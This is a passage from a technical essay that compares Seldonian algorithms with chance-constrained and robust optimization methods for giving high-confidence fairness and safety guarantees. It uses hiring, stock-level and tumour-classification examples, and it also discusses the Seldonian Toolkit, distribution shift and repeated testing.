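Whether this refutes the "no variant" claim depends on what counts as a variant. A violation probability is an average of ones and zeros, so expected-value constraints are a generalization of chance constraints, and someone could reasonably exclude them from the variants. But Thomas and colleagues describe their search as covering stochastic programming in general, which includes expected-value constraints.

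Data-driven robust optimization could have handled the example too, with one change. The first step yields a collection of plausible distributions, and nothing prevents the planner from bounding an average over that collection instead of a quantile. The company can calculate a region that contains the true average gaps in score and aptitude between the groups with probability 95%. Because Z is a linear function of those two gaps, the region limits d for every line at once. For large samples the constraint is

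|d̂(θ)| + 2.45 s(θ)/√n ≤ 0.1

where d̂ is the estimated d, s is the sample standard deviation of Z and n is the number of pairs. The factor is 2.45, compared with 1.96 in the t-test of quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR), because the bound has to hold for all lines together. In exchange, the company doesn't have to split its data.

With 10,000 applicants, the margin is about 0.048. The company almost always gets a line, typically with a slope of 0.974 and a squared error of 0.95. With the same data, QNDLR returns a line only about 60% of the time, and its typical squared error is 0.96. A modest change to a method from 2014 therefore does slightly better on this example than the algorithm designed for it. Both methods rely on approximate normality in general, although the data in this example are normal. The advantage shrinks as the model grows. With nine exam scores, as in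 the Brazilian student data, the factor rises from 2.45 to 4.28, while the t-test's factor for a single candidate stays at 1.96.

Thomas and colleagues say that data-driven robust optimization is unsuitable for their applications because it handles only convex constraints and certain objectives. This claim is too strong for linear regression. The limit on d is convex, and the company can minimize the squared error in its sample because the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Their objection is sounder for classification, because error rates change in jumps as a classifier's weights change, and a limit on the ratio of two such rates is generally not convex. They call data-driven robust optimization "powerful and particularly computationally efficient" where its assumptions hold, and suggest weakening those assumptions as future work.

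Machine learning had its own precedent in Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimizes one kind of classification error while limiting the other. The tumour example is a problem of this type, because the network should minimize false alarms while classifying at most 0.1% of malignant tumours as benign.

Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints*, look for the best weighted combination of a finite collection of classifiers. They replace the error rates with averages of a convex loss, as Nemirovski and Shapiro did for chance constraints, and tighten the limit on the sample average for one error by an amount proportional to 1/√n. With high probability, the combination meets the original limit with no added tolerance, and its other error is close to the lowest possible. They also show that the same technique, applied to chance-constrained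 programming, yields solutions that satisfy the true constraint with high probability even though the distribution is unknown.

This is a Seldonian guarantee for one particular g, eight years before the *Science* paper. The published version doesn't express the hiring constraint, because it limits the error for one class and the company needs to limit a difference between two groups. But the extension is small, because the proof relies on sample averages being close to true averages for all combinations at once, and that also holds for the average of Z if prediction errors are bounded.

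The method is less practical for the tumour example than its fit suggests. No classifier can pass unless the tightening is smaller than 0.001. Even for a single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million malignant tumours for a tightening that small. A hospital that has already trained a network can instead validate it with the binomial test on 2,995 fresh malignant tumours, provided the network misses none of them.

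The "no variant" claim holds for the kinds of program that Thomas and colleagues discuss in that passage, which are scenario programs and ambiguous chance constraints with a known set, but not for the wider field. By 2019, one published approach could express the hiring constraint directly, and two others needed only small changes. The Seldonian framework's generality and the interface that lets a user choose g were new, more than the guarantee itself.

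### Testing several candidates

QNDLR tests only one candidate, so an unlucky choice wastes all the data held back for the test. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question whether testing several would be better. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to test several. It was published too late to count against the 2019 claim, but it is one of the closest matches to the Seldonian guarantee.

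The method starts with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the threshold above which it reports a tumour. For each setting on a finite list, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, using calibration data not used in training. It then corrects for the number of tests, so that the probability of wrongly passing even one setting is at most δ. The user may pick any setting that passes, including the one that performs best on the same calibration data. If none passes, the method returns no setting, which amounts to NSF. The risk can be any average of a bounded loss, and it doesn't have to be convex or to rise steadily with the setting.

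The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests, as the insulin algorithm did with its 28 bounds. *Learn then Test* also describes fixed sequence testing, which can be much less conservative. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually with the safest first. The procedure tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first failure. An error can occur only if the first unacceptable setting passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

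In the hiring example, a company with 10,000 applicants could use D₁ to find the slope whose estimated d is zero. It would then use D₂ to test that slope and successively lower ones, in steps of 0.001, and keep the last one that passes. The first slope passes about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for QNDLR's single candidate. The final slope is typically about 0.968, with a squared error of 0.94. Part of the gain comes from using the full δ on each side of the test, which QNDLR could also do.

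### Controlling the average risk

*Conformal Policy Control* also searches from cautious settings to bolder ones, but offers a different kind of guarantee. The setting limits how far the deployed policy may depart from the safe one. The method raises this limit as long as the estimated risk, including an allowance for the next, unseen case, stays within the tolerance α. It stops at the first value that fails, even if the estimates for bolder values look acceptable.

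Earlier methods of this type required the loss to fall steadily as the setting became more cautious. *Conformal Policy Control* replaces that requirement with smoothness and stability conditions, under which changing one calibration case has little effect on the result. The user doesn't need a correct model of the environment, but the method assumes that the environment stays the same. In tests on designing biological sequences, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

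The guarantee covers only the average loss, so it has no δ. When the loss is a yes-or-no failure, a conformal method with 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% limit can accept up to 49 failures, while the binomial test with δ = 0.05 accepts up to 38. The extra 11 allow a better objective value, but a user who calibrates only once may end up with a risk well above 5%. This matters more to a hospital that will train one network and use it for years than to a company that recalibrates every day, because the company's good and bad draws tend to average out.

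The two methods also treat a new solution differently. A Seldonian safety test either certifies it or rejects it, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* regulates a new policy by mixing it with the old one. At deployment it draws actions and rejects some, so that the accepted actions follow the permitted mixture. Behaviour stays close to the old policy's if the new policy is poor, and can move further from it if the new policy is good. The user can later choose a different tolerance without retraining either policy. Mixing is more useful than returning NSF when a trusted policy exists, but it doesn't help the company in the hiring example, which has no line that it knows to be fair.

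### Ranking the variants

The table ranks the methods from the closest match to the most distant. The most important criterion is whether a method satisfies Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for a finite sample, without assumptions that the user can't check. The second is the range of constraint functions it can handle. Convexity matters more when the guarantee depends on it than when it only makes a good candidate easier to find. All the methods that learn from data assume i.i.d. observations. The table also includes expected-value constraints, *Learn then Test* and *Conformal Policy Control*, which are related methods but not strictly chance-constrained programs.

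| Method | Knowledge of the distribution | Constraints | Convexity | Finite-sample confidence 1 − δ | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, then validate | None for violation probabilities; a range for averages | Violation probabilities and averages | Not needed | Yes | Yes, if the candidate fails |
| *Learn then Test* | Same | Same, for a finite list of settings | Not needed | Yes | Yes, if no setting passes |
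| Sample averages with a margin, including Neyman–Pearson classification | Same | Violation probabilities and averages | Needed by some versions | Yes | Yes, if nothing meets the stricter limit |
| Learned uncertainty set | None | Violation probabilities | Only to solve the program | Yes | Yes, if there are too few data |
| Scenario program | None | Violation probabilities | Needed to fix the sample size in advance | Yes | Yes, if there are too few data or no solution |
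| Data-driven robust optimization | Depends on the test; often a range or independence | Violation probabilities, with g concave in W | Needed | Yes with exact tests; approximate with the bootstrap | Only if the robust program has no solution |
| Ambiguity set built from data | A limit on the tails | Violation probabilities and averages | Only to solve the program | Yes, if the radius is certified | Only if the robust program has no solution |
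| *Conformal Policy Control* | None, but a safe policy and its data | Expected losses | Not needed | No, only on average | No, it moves towards the safe policy |
| Ambiguity set supplied by the user | A set that contains the distribution | Mostly violation probabilities | Usually needed | Not applicable | Only if the program has no solution |
| Standard chance-constrained program | The whole distribution | Violation probabilities | Usually needed | Not applicable | Only if the program has no solution |

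Validation and *Learn then Test* come closest and are practically tied. Validation ranks first because it works for any solution from any source, while *Learn then Test* needs a finite list of solutions. Sample averages with a margin give the same guarantee without splitting the data, but the margin grows with the number or complexity of the solutions. Learned uncertainty sets and scenario programs assume even less about the distribution than a test of averages does, but they can't express the hiring constraint.

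Data-driven robust optimization is the only group of methods in the table that Thomas and colleagues call Seldonian. It ranks in the lower half because its strict versions tend to be very cautious or to need prior knowledge, and the versions that performed best rely on the bootstrap. A user willing to accept a quasi-Seldonian guarantee could reasonably rank it higher, particularly for linear problems with many random quantities.

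The order also changes when data are scarce. Suppose the shop has only 80 days of records and wants α = δ = 0.05. It must set aside 59 days to validate a stock level, which leaves 21 for choosing one. If it picks the highest demand of those 21 days, the stock level passes validation only when the highest demand of all 80 days falls within the 21, which has a probability of 26%. The scenario program uses all 80 days, always returns a stock level and gives the same guarantee.

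## What must the user know in each framework?

Some variants of chance-constrained programming can match the Seldonian guarantee, so much of the case for Seldonian algorithms depends on who has to prevent harm. Thomas and colleagues argue that their framework moves this burden from the user of an algorithm to its designer.

### Users and designers

The designer, usually a machine learning researcher, creates the learning algorithm. The user, who could be almost anyone, applies it to a particular problem. Thomas and colleagues' examples include a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel and a researcher working on a self-driving car. Many users know their own field well but have little training in statistics. UMass Amherst argues that when a system misbehaves, researchers should ask how a better algorithm could have let the user prevent it, instead of what the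 user did wrong.

The hiring example shows how hard it can be for a user to prevent unwanted behaviour. To fix the least-squares line, the company would first have to work out why it favours group B, and the obvious explanations, such as biased records or too little data, are wrong. Fitting a separate line for each group would help, but only if the company knew each new applicant's group and had enough records. In another simulated example, with training data from five people per group, separate lines still gave an average d of 0.42.

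A Seldonian constraint applies to the algorithm, so the designer has to satisfy it before anyone uses the algorithm. The designer first writes down the goal, then builds an interface that lets users define g and δ, and then creates an algorithm that meets the constraint for every g the interface accepts.

Chance-constrained programming divides the work similarly, because the person who writes a solver is rarely the person who models the shop. In the standard program, though, the modeller must supply the distribution, and the solver's author can't do it for them.

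### What each user supplies

The table compares four methods. In all of them, the user also supplies an objective and a set of possible solutions.

| Item | Standard chance-constrained program | Robust program with a Wasserstein ball | Scenario program using records | Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | All of it | Records and a limit on the tails | Records | Records, and sometimes a range |
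| Constraint | A formula g(θ, W) | A formula g(θ, W) | A formula g(θ, W) | A way to estimate g(θ) from records |
| Risk level α | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if g limits a violation probability |
| Confidence parameter δ | No | Yes, to set the radius | Yes | Yes |
| Structure of the problem | Usually convex, with a convenient distribution | A form that the solver can handle | Convex, to fix the sample size in advance | None for the guarantee, but the search for a candidate must work |
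| Fallback | If no solution is feasible | If no solution is feasible | If there are too few records or no feasible solution | Whenever the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) |

The two frameworks' entries in the constraint row are more alike than they look. The shop can write W − θ without knowing how often it will be positive, and the company can write a formula for the difference between two prediction errors without knowing its average. Both users describe how to score a solution on one observation and leave the probability or the average to the method.

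### Three ways to specify g

In the simplest interface for the designer, the user writes a sample statistic, a function ĝ that takes a solution and some data and returns unbiased estimates of g(θ). For the hiring example, the company could supply Z − 0.1 and −Z − 0.1 as two constraints, where Z is the difference between the errors for a pair of applicants. The algorithm then estimates the averages and bounds them. This interface is flexible, but the user has to write the function and know that its estimates are unbiased.

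In a second interface, the user types an expression that combines base variables the designer has defined in advance, such as the false negative rate for men. For example, a university could type |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to keep the false negative rates for men and women within ten percentage points of each other. *Advanced Topics*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial by the team behind the framework, credits the idea for this interface to Stephen Giguere.

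The algorithm combines the confidence intervals for the base variables one operation at a time, following the expression. In the earlier example, suppose the invitation rate is between 0.20 and 0.24 for men and between 0.17 and 0.22 for women. The difference is then between −0.02 and 0.07, so its absolute value is at most 0.07 and the classifier passes.

This convenience increases the amount of data needed. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation page *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, the software divides the user's δ among the base variables. If the hiring company typed its constraint as a difference between two average errors, each with its own interval, the margin with 10,000 applicants would be about 0.07, compared with 0.043 for a test of paired differences. The typed version would need about 2.6 times as much data to match the smaller margin.

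In the third interface, the user only has to recognize a bad outcome. In the insulin example, a medical researcher looks at past blood sugar records and marks those with dangerously low levels. If U is the event that a bad outcome occurs, the constraint function is

g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | current policy)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm won't return a policy that makes bad outcomes more common than under the current policy. *Advanced Topics* points out that the user can replace the second term with a fixed number p. That turns the constraint into the nested guarantee from earlier, with α = p. In the original version, the user doesn't have to choose an α because the constraint compares the new policy with the current one.

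Labelling is easiest when the data record what happened after each decision. For a classifier, the user may have to label every possible prediction for each past case according to whether it would have been harmful. A regression model can make infinitely many predictions, so the user needs to write a rule that labels them.

The inputs to the insulin algorithm include a starting distribution of dose settings and a short list of alternatives to test. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm suits users who already have a few ideas for improvement. A physician may well have such ideas, but they are still expert knowledge. The paper therefore somewhat understates what the user must know when it describes the algorithm as needing no statistical training, extra data analysis or further tuning of settings.

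### A tolerance or a penalty weight

The user of non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR) chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable |d|, which is 0.1 in the hiring example. The user of a penalty method chooses λ, the weight on |d| in the objective. Thomas and colleagues argue that ε is easier to choose because it is in the units of prediction error. A manager can decide, without looking at any data, that a gap of 0.1 points of aptitude is tolerable. The weight λ sets how much extra squared error is acceptable per unit reduction in |d|, and its effect depends on how much accuracy the company has to give up to reduce |d|.

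The λ of about 4.9 that keeps the average d within the limit of 0.1 was found by simulating 1,000 training sets for each value tried, whereas a real company has only one training set.

λ is hard to interpret because the right value depends on the form of the penalty. Under the true distribution, minimizing the squared error plus λ|d|, as in the supplement's formula, gives a slope of (2 + λ)/3 for any λ up to 1, so a λ of 0.85 would be enough to meet a tolerance of 0.1. If the penalty is on d² instead, the required λ is five times as large, 4.25. That is closer to the reported value, so the simulations may have used a squared penalty. By contrast, a tolerance of 0.1 means the same thing in both cases.

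Thomas and colleagues also object that no value of λ protects against an unlucky sample. Even if λ is large enough to force the estimated d to zero, the true |d| is still above 0.1 for about 11% of companies with 1,000 applicants and about 60% of companies with 100. This problem doesn't come from the units, because a tolerance also fails if the algorithm applies it to the sample without a margin for error. In the plug-in version of the hiring example, the tolerance failed this way for half of all companies.

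Seldonian algorithms still allow trade-offs. A physician may treat a limit on low blood sugar as non-negotiable but want to balance good average blood sugar against the long-term effects of high insulin levels. A Seldonian algorithm can enforce the limit and use a penalty in its objective to handle the trade-off.

This argument applies to penalty methods but not to chance constraints, which have no λ. The risk level α is a probability, and any threshold inside g(θ, W) is in the natural units of the problem, such as units of stock. Thomas and colleagues instead object that chance constraints require the user to know the distribution.

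The advantage of ε also depends on g having meaningful units. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the threshold τ to a learned harm score whose zero point is arbitrary, so choosing τ may be no easier than choosing λ.

### The Seldonian Toolkit

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) implements these interfaces in software. It divides the 2019 paper's "user" into a domain expert, such as a doctor or hiring manager, who defines what is unsafe or unfair, and a software engineer, who builds the system. Machine learning experts supply the algorithm. The toolkit has an Engine that trains and tests models, an Experiments Library that compares them with other methods, and a graphical interface for writing constraints.

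The basic version of the Seldonian framework requires very little from the user. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C*, the user provides 1,000 data points, two constraints written as text, and a δ for each constraint. Helper functions set everything else, including the model and the optimizer's settings.

A realistic problem takes more work, as in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, which trains a model on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The user has to extract each person's sex from a column that combines it with marital status, convert 13 categorical features into numerical columns, and describe the resulting 59 features in a separate file. The script also sets the share of data for the safety test, the learning rates and the number of optimization steps. These settings can't weaken the guarantee, but bad ones can make the algorithm return NSF. *Conformal Policy Control*'s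 claim that Seldonian algorithms remove the need for trial-and-error tuning is true of the weight on the safety constraint, but not of the optimizer settings, which the tutorial recommends changing when the search for a candidate fails.

The graphical interface is closer to what a domain expert could use. The expert can build an expression by dragging blocks, or click a button for one of five common fairness definitions and edit it. But according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, the interface only saves a specification file, which someone then has to run with the Engine or the Experiments Library. According to the toolkit's home page, future releases will include a version that needs no programming.

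The documentation also calls δ "the confidence level", although δ is the allowed probability of failure. A hiring manager who wants 95% confidence and sets δ to 0.95 would get a guarantee that holds with only 5% probability.

### What the user still has to judge

People must define what counts as harm, because no interface can do it for them. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* says that individual computer scientists shouldn't choose the definition of fairness for a loan system. It recommends involving social scientists, fairness researchers, domain experts, representatives of the affected communities and perhaps lawmakers. The toolkit can enforce the definition they choose, but the guarantee is of little use if that definition is a bad one.

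Choosing δ and ε also takes judgement. The *Overview* lists 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as common values of δ, but these are conventions, and a hospital may need a much smaller value. A user may be familiar with the units of ε without knowing how large it should be or how much data a strict value requires. In the hiring example, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of applicants needed before any line is likely to pass from about 1,900 to about 190,000. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) warns that when ε, δ and the data set are all very small, it may be impossible for any useful algorithm to give the guarantee.

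Some requirements conflict no matter how much data there is. For example, a university predicting grades can't keep the differences between groups small in both average predictions and average errors, so it has to decide which difference to accept.

If it asks for both to be small, it will get No Solution Found (NSF), but it won't learn why. *Tutorial D* lists poor optimizer settings, too little data and overly strict constraints as possible causes, and *Advanced Topics* lists explaining the cause as an open problem. The Experiments Library can help by running the algorithm on resampled data sets of different sizes and plotting how often it returns a solution. But in the loan tutorial, the largest resampled set is no bigger than the original. With that setup, a hiring company with 1,000 applicants would see a curve close to zero whether its constraints conflicted or it just needed another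 thousand records.

Users must also judge whether their records represent the people that the model will be used on, and remember that a retry after a failed safety test needs new test data. (Changing the optimizer's settings is harmless if the search never found a candidate to test.)

### The reply from optimization

Someone who works on chance-constrained programs could object that packaged software can do the same work for the user. Suppose the shopkeeper uses a scenario solver and enters the sales records, the formula W − θ, α and δ. The software checks whether there are enough records, solves the program and returns a stock level. The shopkeeper doesn't need to know the distribution of demand or understand the proof about support constraints, just as the user of NDLR doesn't need to understand Hoeffding's inequality.

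This reply is convincing for requirements on single outcomes. If the problem is convex, the scenario solver may even be easier to use, because the shopkeeper doesn't have to split the data or tune a candidate search. The shopkeeper must know that the problem is convex, but software can check this for many standard forms.

The other chance-constrained programs require more knowledge from the user than a scenario program does. A robust solver with a Wasserstein ball also takes records, a constraint and two probabilities, but a radius that comes with a guarantee depends on a bound on the distribution's tails, which the user has to justify. A user who supplies the ambiguity set directly needs to know even more, and a user of the standard program must know the full distribution. Seldonian algorithms therefore require much less expertise than the standard program, but little or no less than a scenario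 program.

But a scenario program could not express the hiring constraint, however it was packaged. The Seldonian Toolkit's clearest advantage is therefore the range of constraints its users can write, including ones on averages, ratios and differences between groups.

### Evidence on ease of use

No user study of the Seldonian Toolkit appears to have been published. Hoag and colleagues report that six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts were applying it to different problems and giving feedback, which they don't describe. They presented the toolkit in the demonstration track of the software engineering conference ICSE, whose organizers ask for validation results for mature tools or a study design for early prototypes. The claim that Seldonian algorithms are easier to use rests on argument and demonstrations. Even positive feedback from these students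 would be weak evidence that doctors or hiring managers would find the toolkit easy to use.

Research on similar tools gives some indirect evidence. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) found that practitioners wanted more help learning about fairness while they used the tools, and wanted the tools to resemble software they already knew. Existing toolkits also lacked the fairness measures one participant needed for a recommendation system. The Seldonian Toolkit addresses these needs at least in part, because it has tutorials, works with popular libraries such as scikit-learn and PyTorch, and lets users write their own constraints.

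*Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2020) presents Fairkit-learn, a tool that takes nearly the opposite approach to Seldonian algorithms. It trains many models and shows the user those with the best trade-offs between fairness and quality. In a study with 54 students, those who used it chose models with a better balance of the two than those who used other toolkits. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, who wrote the paper, criticize algorithms of the Seldonian type for enforcing fairness without showing users the effect on model quality. The Seldonian Toolkit's Experiments Library later addressed this gap by plotting accuracy. The study didn't test Seldonian algorithms, but it suggests that people can choose a trade-off reasonably well when software shows them the options, which weakens the case against penalty methods. But Fairkit-learn doesn't guarantee that the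 chosen model will be fair on new data, so its users would still need a safety test.

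## What happens when future data differ or the procedure is repeated?

Each guarantee refers to a single distribution. In Küçükyavuz and Jiang's chance constraint, one distribution generates every value of W. In a Seldonian constraint, the distribution that generated the training data also determines g, so a line that is acceptable for last year's applicants may be unacceptable for next year's.

Suppose the shop stocks 132.9 units, which gives a 5% risk of running out when mean demand is 100. If the mean rises to 110 and the standard deviation stays at 20, the risk becomes about 12.6%. The shop would need 142.9 units to bring it back to 5%.

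A safety test on the old records can't detect a coming rise in demand, because those records would be the same without it. For example, a stock of 140 has a risk of 2.3% before the rise and passes the binomial test on 1,000 old days more than 99% of the time, but its risk after the rise is 6.7%.

Having more old records can make the shop more likely to exceed a 5% risk of running out after the rise. If it stocks enough to meet the highest of 59 recorded demands, the risk is still at most 5% for about 61% of possible sets of 59 records, because the margin for sampling error happens to cover the rise. If it stocks enough to meet the 39th highest of 1,000, that margin is much smaller and the risk is almost always above 5%.

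*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), an early paper in the line of work that led to the Seldonian framework, warns that its guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. It adds that the error from wrongly assuming a normally distributed average may then be minor by comparison. Whether an algorithm is Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian may therefore matter less than whether the data are still representative.

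### When group proportions change

In the hiring example, a change in the relative sizes of groups A and B doesn't affect d, which compares averages within each group. But suppose that in both groups, 80% of applicants apply directly and 20% come through an agency. A line has a d of 0.05 among direct applicants and 0.20 among agency applicants, so its overall d is 0.08, which is acceptable. If the agency's share rises to half in both groups, d rises to 0.125.

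Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, calls this kind of change demographic shift and develops Seldonian algorithms for it. They assume that the proportions of the categories may change but that the distribution within each category stays the same. Old records can then represent future applicants if each record from category t gets the weight

w(t) = future share of category t / past share of category t

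The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for direct applicants and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for agency applicants. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, the correct future value. Every category of future applicant must appear in the old data, because reweighting cannot add information about a category with no observations.

Let H₁, …, Hₙ be the old observations of a quantity whose future average the user wants to limit, and let Tᵢ be the category of observation i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

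future average ≤ (1/n) Σ w(Tᵢ)Hᵢ + R′√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This is Hoeffding's inequality applied to the weighted observations, and R′ is their range. If H lies between −3 and 3, the weights in the example widen the range from 6 to 15, so the test needs 6.25 times as much data for the same margin. A t bound needs only about 56% more data if H has a mean near zero and the same variance in both categories, because the weights then increase the standard deviation by only 25%.

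Users rarely know future proportions exactly, so Giguere's method also accepts limits, such as an agency share between 20% and 50%. The algorithm searches numerically for the proportions within those limits that give the largest upper bound, and returns the candidate only if that bound is at most zero. If the search misses the worst case, the bound may be too low. The method also assumes the past shares are known, although in practice the user may have to estimate them.

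Giguere tested the algorithms on the Brazilian student classification task from the 2019 experiments, with the same five definitions of fairness between men and women. This time, the racial mix of students could change. If a racial group's past share was p, its future share could be anywhere from 0.7p to 0.7p + 0.3, so a group that made up 10% of past students could make up 7% to 37% of future students. After training each model, Giguere searched for the permitted mix that made it most unfair.

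Under all five definitions of fairness, the standard Seldonian algorithms returned models that were fair for the original mix but broke the limit in more than 5% of trials after the change. The new algorithms did not. But the version based on Hoeffding's inequality never returned a model, so it could not have broken the limit. The t version returned models consistently once it had enough data. Each estimate came from only 25 trials, and 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%.

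Protecting against the change also reduced accuracy. In most of the experiments, the best linear model that stayed fair under every permitted mix was about five percentage points less accurate than the best one that was fair only for the original mix. The accuracy of the new algorithms was usually well below that of either model.

Giguere attributes the shortfall to limited data. For predictive equality, the most accurate model that was fair for the original mix had g ≈ −0.0126, while the most accurate one still fair after the change had g ≈ −0.0021. Certifying the second model requires a margin for sampling error one-sixth as large, and so about 36 times as much data, even if the weights add no noise.

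Chance-constrained programs can use weights too. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a form of sample average approximation in which each sampled value has its own probability. A shop that expects more holidays can therefore give its holiday records more weight. But the binomial formulas from earlier sections assume equal weights, so the shop would need a different bound for its guarantee.

### Limiting the overall change

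Sometimes the user can't name the category whose share will change. Giguere's second method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the future and past distributions to a number r that the user chooses. If h(Z) is the quantity to control, its future average is at most

E[h(Z)] + inf over c > 0 of [r + ln E[exp(c(h(Z) − E[h(Z)]))]] / c

where the expected values are over the past distribution. Since the user doesn't know that distribution, the algorithm takes the worst case over a set that contains it with high probability. Giguere makes the calculation manageable by assuming that h takes only finitely many values, as it does when it records whether a harmful event occurred. In experiments on the same student data, this method also kept models fair after the change, at a cost in accuracy and data.

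In chance-constrained programming, planners usually handle an expected change in distribution by enlarging the ambiguity set until it covers the change. With a Wasserstein ball, they can add two radii. Suppose a ball of radius r around the empirical distribution of the records contains the past distribution with probability 1 − δ, and the future distribution is at most a distance s from the past one. A ball of radius r + s then contains the future distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, so a solution that is robust over the larger ball keeps its nested guarantee after the change.

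How much this costs depends on the kind of set. Suppose the shop knows the old distribution exactly and wants to prepare for a rise in mean demand from 100 to 110. Except for the no-change set, each set below is just large enough to include the new normal distribution.

| What the shop prepares for | Stock needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 132.9 |
| A normal distribution with a mean between 100 and 110 | 142.9 |
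| Any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.125 | 159.0 |
| Any distribution with a mean of at most 110 and a standard deviation of 20 | 197.2 |
| Any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 10 | 341.3 |

Protecting against every distribution in the Wasserstein ball is so expensive because the whole change in demand could fall on a few days. Raising demand by 10 units every day shifts the distribution by the same distance as raising it by 200 units on 5% of days, so the shop has to prepare for both.

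For a yes-or-no event such as running out, Giguere's divergence formula gives the same result as the Kullback–Leibler ball that Jiang and Guan use for chance constraints. The methods differ more in how they use it. Giguere's algorithms use it to test a candidate, and g can be a difference between groups, as in the hiring example. A robust chance-constrained program uses it to search for the best solution, but its standard form covers only violation probabilities.

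Both approaches replace the assumption that the distribution stays the same with the assumption that it changes only within stated limits, which the data can't establish. Past records may show how far demand has moved, but someone still has to judge whether the next change could be larger. The guarantee may fail if the limits are too narrow, while limits that are too wide leave the shop with far too much stock or the company with No Solution Found (NSF).

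### New environments from the same source

In *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) treat each environment as one data point. Their Seldonian algorithms train on some environments and guarantee safe behaviour with high probability in new ones drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose a chain of shops is about to open new branches. Mean daily demand varies between branches with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and each branch's daily demand varies around its own mean with a standard deviation of 20. If both distributions are normal, a daily stock of 132.9 keeps the risk of running out on a given day to 5% or less at only half of the branches, while a stock of 149.3 is enough at 95% of them. A branch mean of 110 is now within the variation that the guarantee allows for.

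If the chain doesn't know these distributions, it can choose a stock level and check it at 59 randomly selected branches. If the level is acceptable at all of them, the chain can be 95% confident that it is acceptable at at least 95% of branches. The check requires enough records from each branch to determine its risk. A million days of records from three branches would be a sample of only three environments.

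The user doesn't have to set limits on the change, but the new environments must come from the same source as the old ones. A recession that lowers or raises demand at every branch would break that assumption.

### Running the algorithm repeatedly

A common response to change is to train again on newer data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. But every run is another chance to return an unacceptable solution. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of k runs does so is at most min{1, kδ}. (Their paper prints this bound as min{1, 2δ}, apparently a misprint.)

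For ten runs with δ = 0.05, the bound on the probability that at least one fails is 0.5. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability exactly 5%, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. It can be much lower if the runs share most of their data, because they then tend to fail together. A company that retrains every day for a year will get at most about 18 unacceptable models on average, whether or not the runs are independent.

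To keep the total at 5%, the user can split δ across the runs. With ten runs, each gets 0.5%. In the shop's binomial test, each run then needs 104 fresh days without a shortage instead of 59. If the number of runs is unknown, the user can assign δ/(i(i + 1)) to run i, because these amounts add up to at most δ. The first run gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth run needs about 2.6 times as much data as a single run at 5%.

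The same problem arises when the shop tests one stock level repeatedly as records accumulate. It could test after 59 days and allow no shortages, then after 93 days and allow one, and again after 124, 153 and 181 days, allowing one more each time. If the stock level's shortage risk is just above 5%, each test alone would pass it less than 5% of the time. But if the shop stops at the first pass, the stock level has about a 12% chance of passing.

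A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of upper bounds U₁, U₂, … that satisfies

Pr(g(θ) ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

The user can check after every observation and stop at any time, because all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. Making them hold simultaneously requires a somewhat wider margin at each sample size. The guarantee still covers only a solution that the user chose without looking at the test data.

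### Reusing the test data

After getting No Solution Found (NSF), a company may adjust its settings and test a new candidate on the same test data. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the company learned from the first test. If it learned only that the candidate failed, and it chooses each new candidate from the training data, then the training data determine the order of candidates in advance. By Boole's inequality, k attempts have a total failure probability of at most kδ. The original guarantee of δ no longer holds, but the company can restore it by planning for k tests from the start.

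If the company also looks at the test data, even kδ may be too low. In the earlier example with 100 unacceptable models, suppose the first candidate fails, and the company then checks how all 100 perform on the test data and submits the best. That model passes with a probability of about 99.4%, even though this is formally only the second test and kδ is therefore 10%.

When learning is repeated, test data can influence later candidate policies indirectly. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed Daedalus, an algorithm that repeatedly collects data, looks for a better policy and deploys it if it passes a safety test. Daedalus puts one fifth of each new batch into a training set and the rest into a test set. If a candidate fails the test, Daedalus keeps the test set and adds to it. After it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set, because the old test data helped decide which policy to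 deploy. That policy produces the next training data, which influence the next candidate, so testing that candidate on the old test data would not be an independent test.

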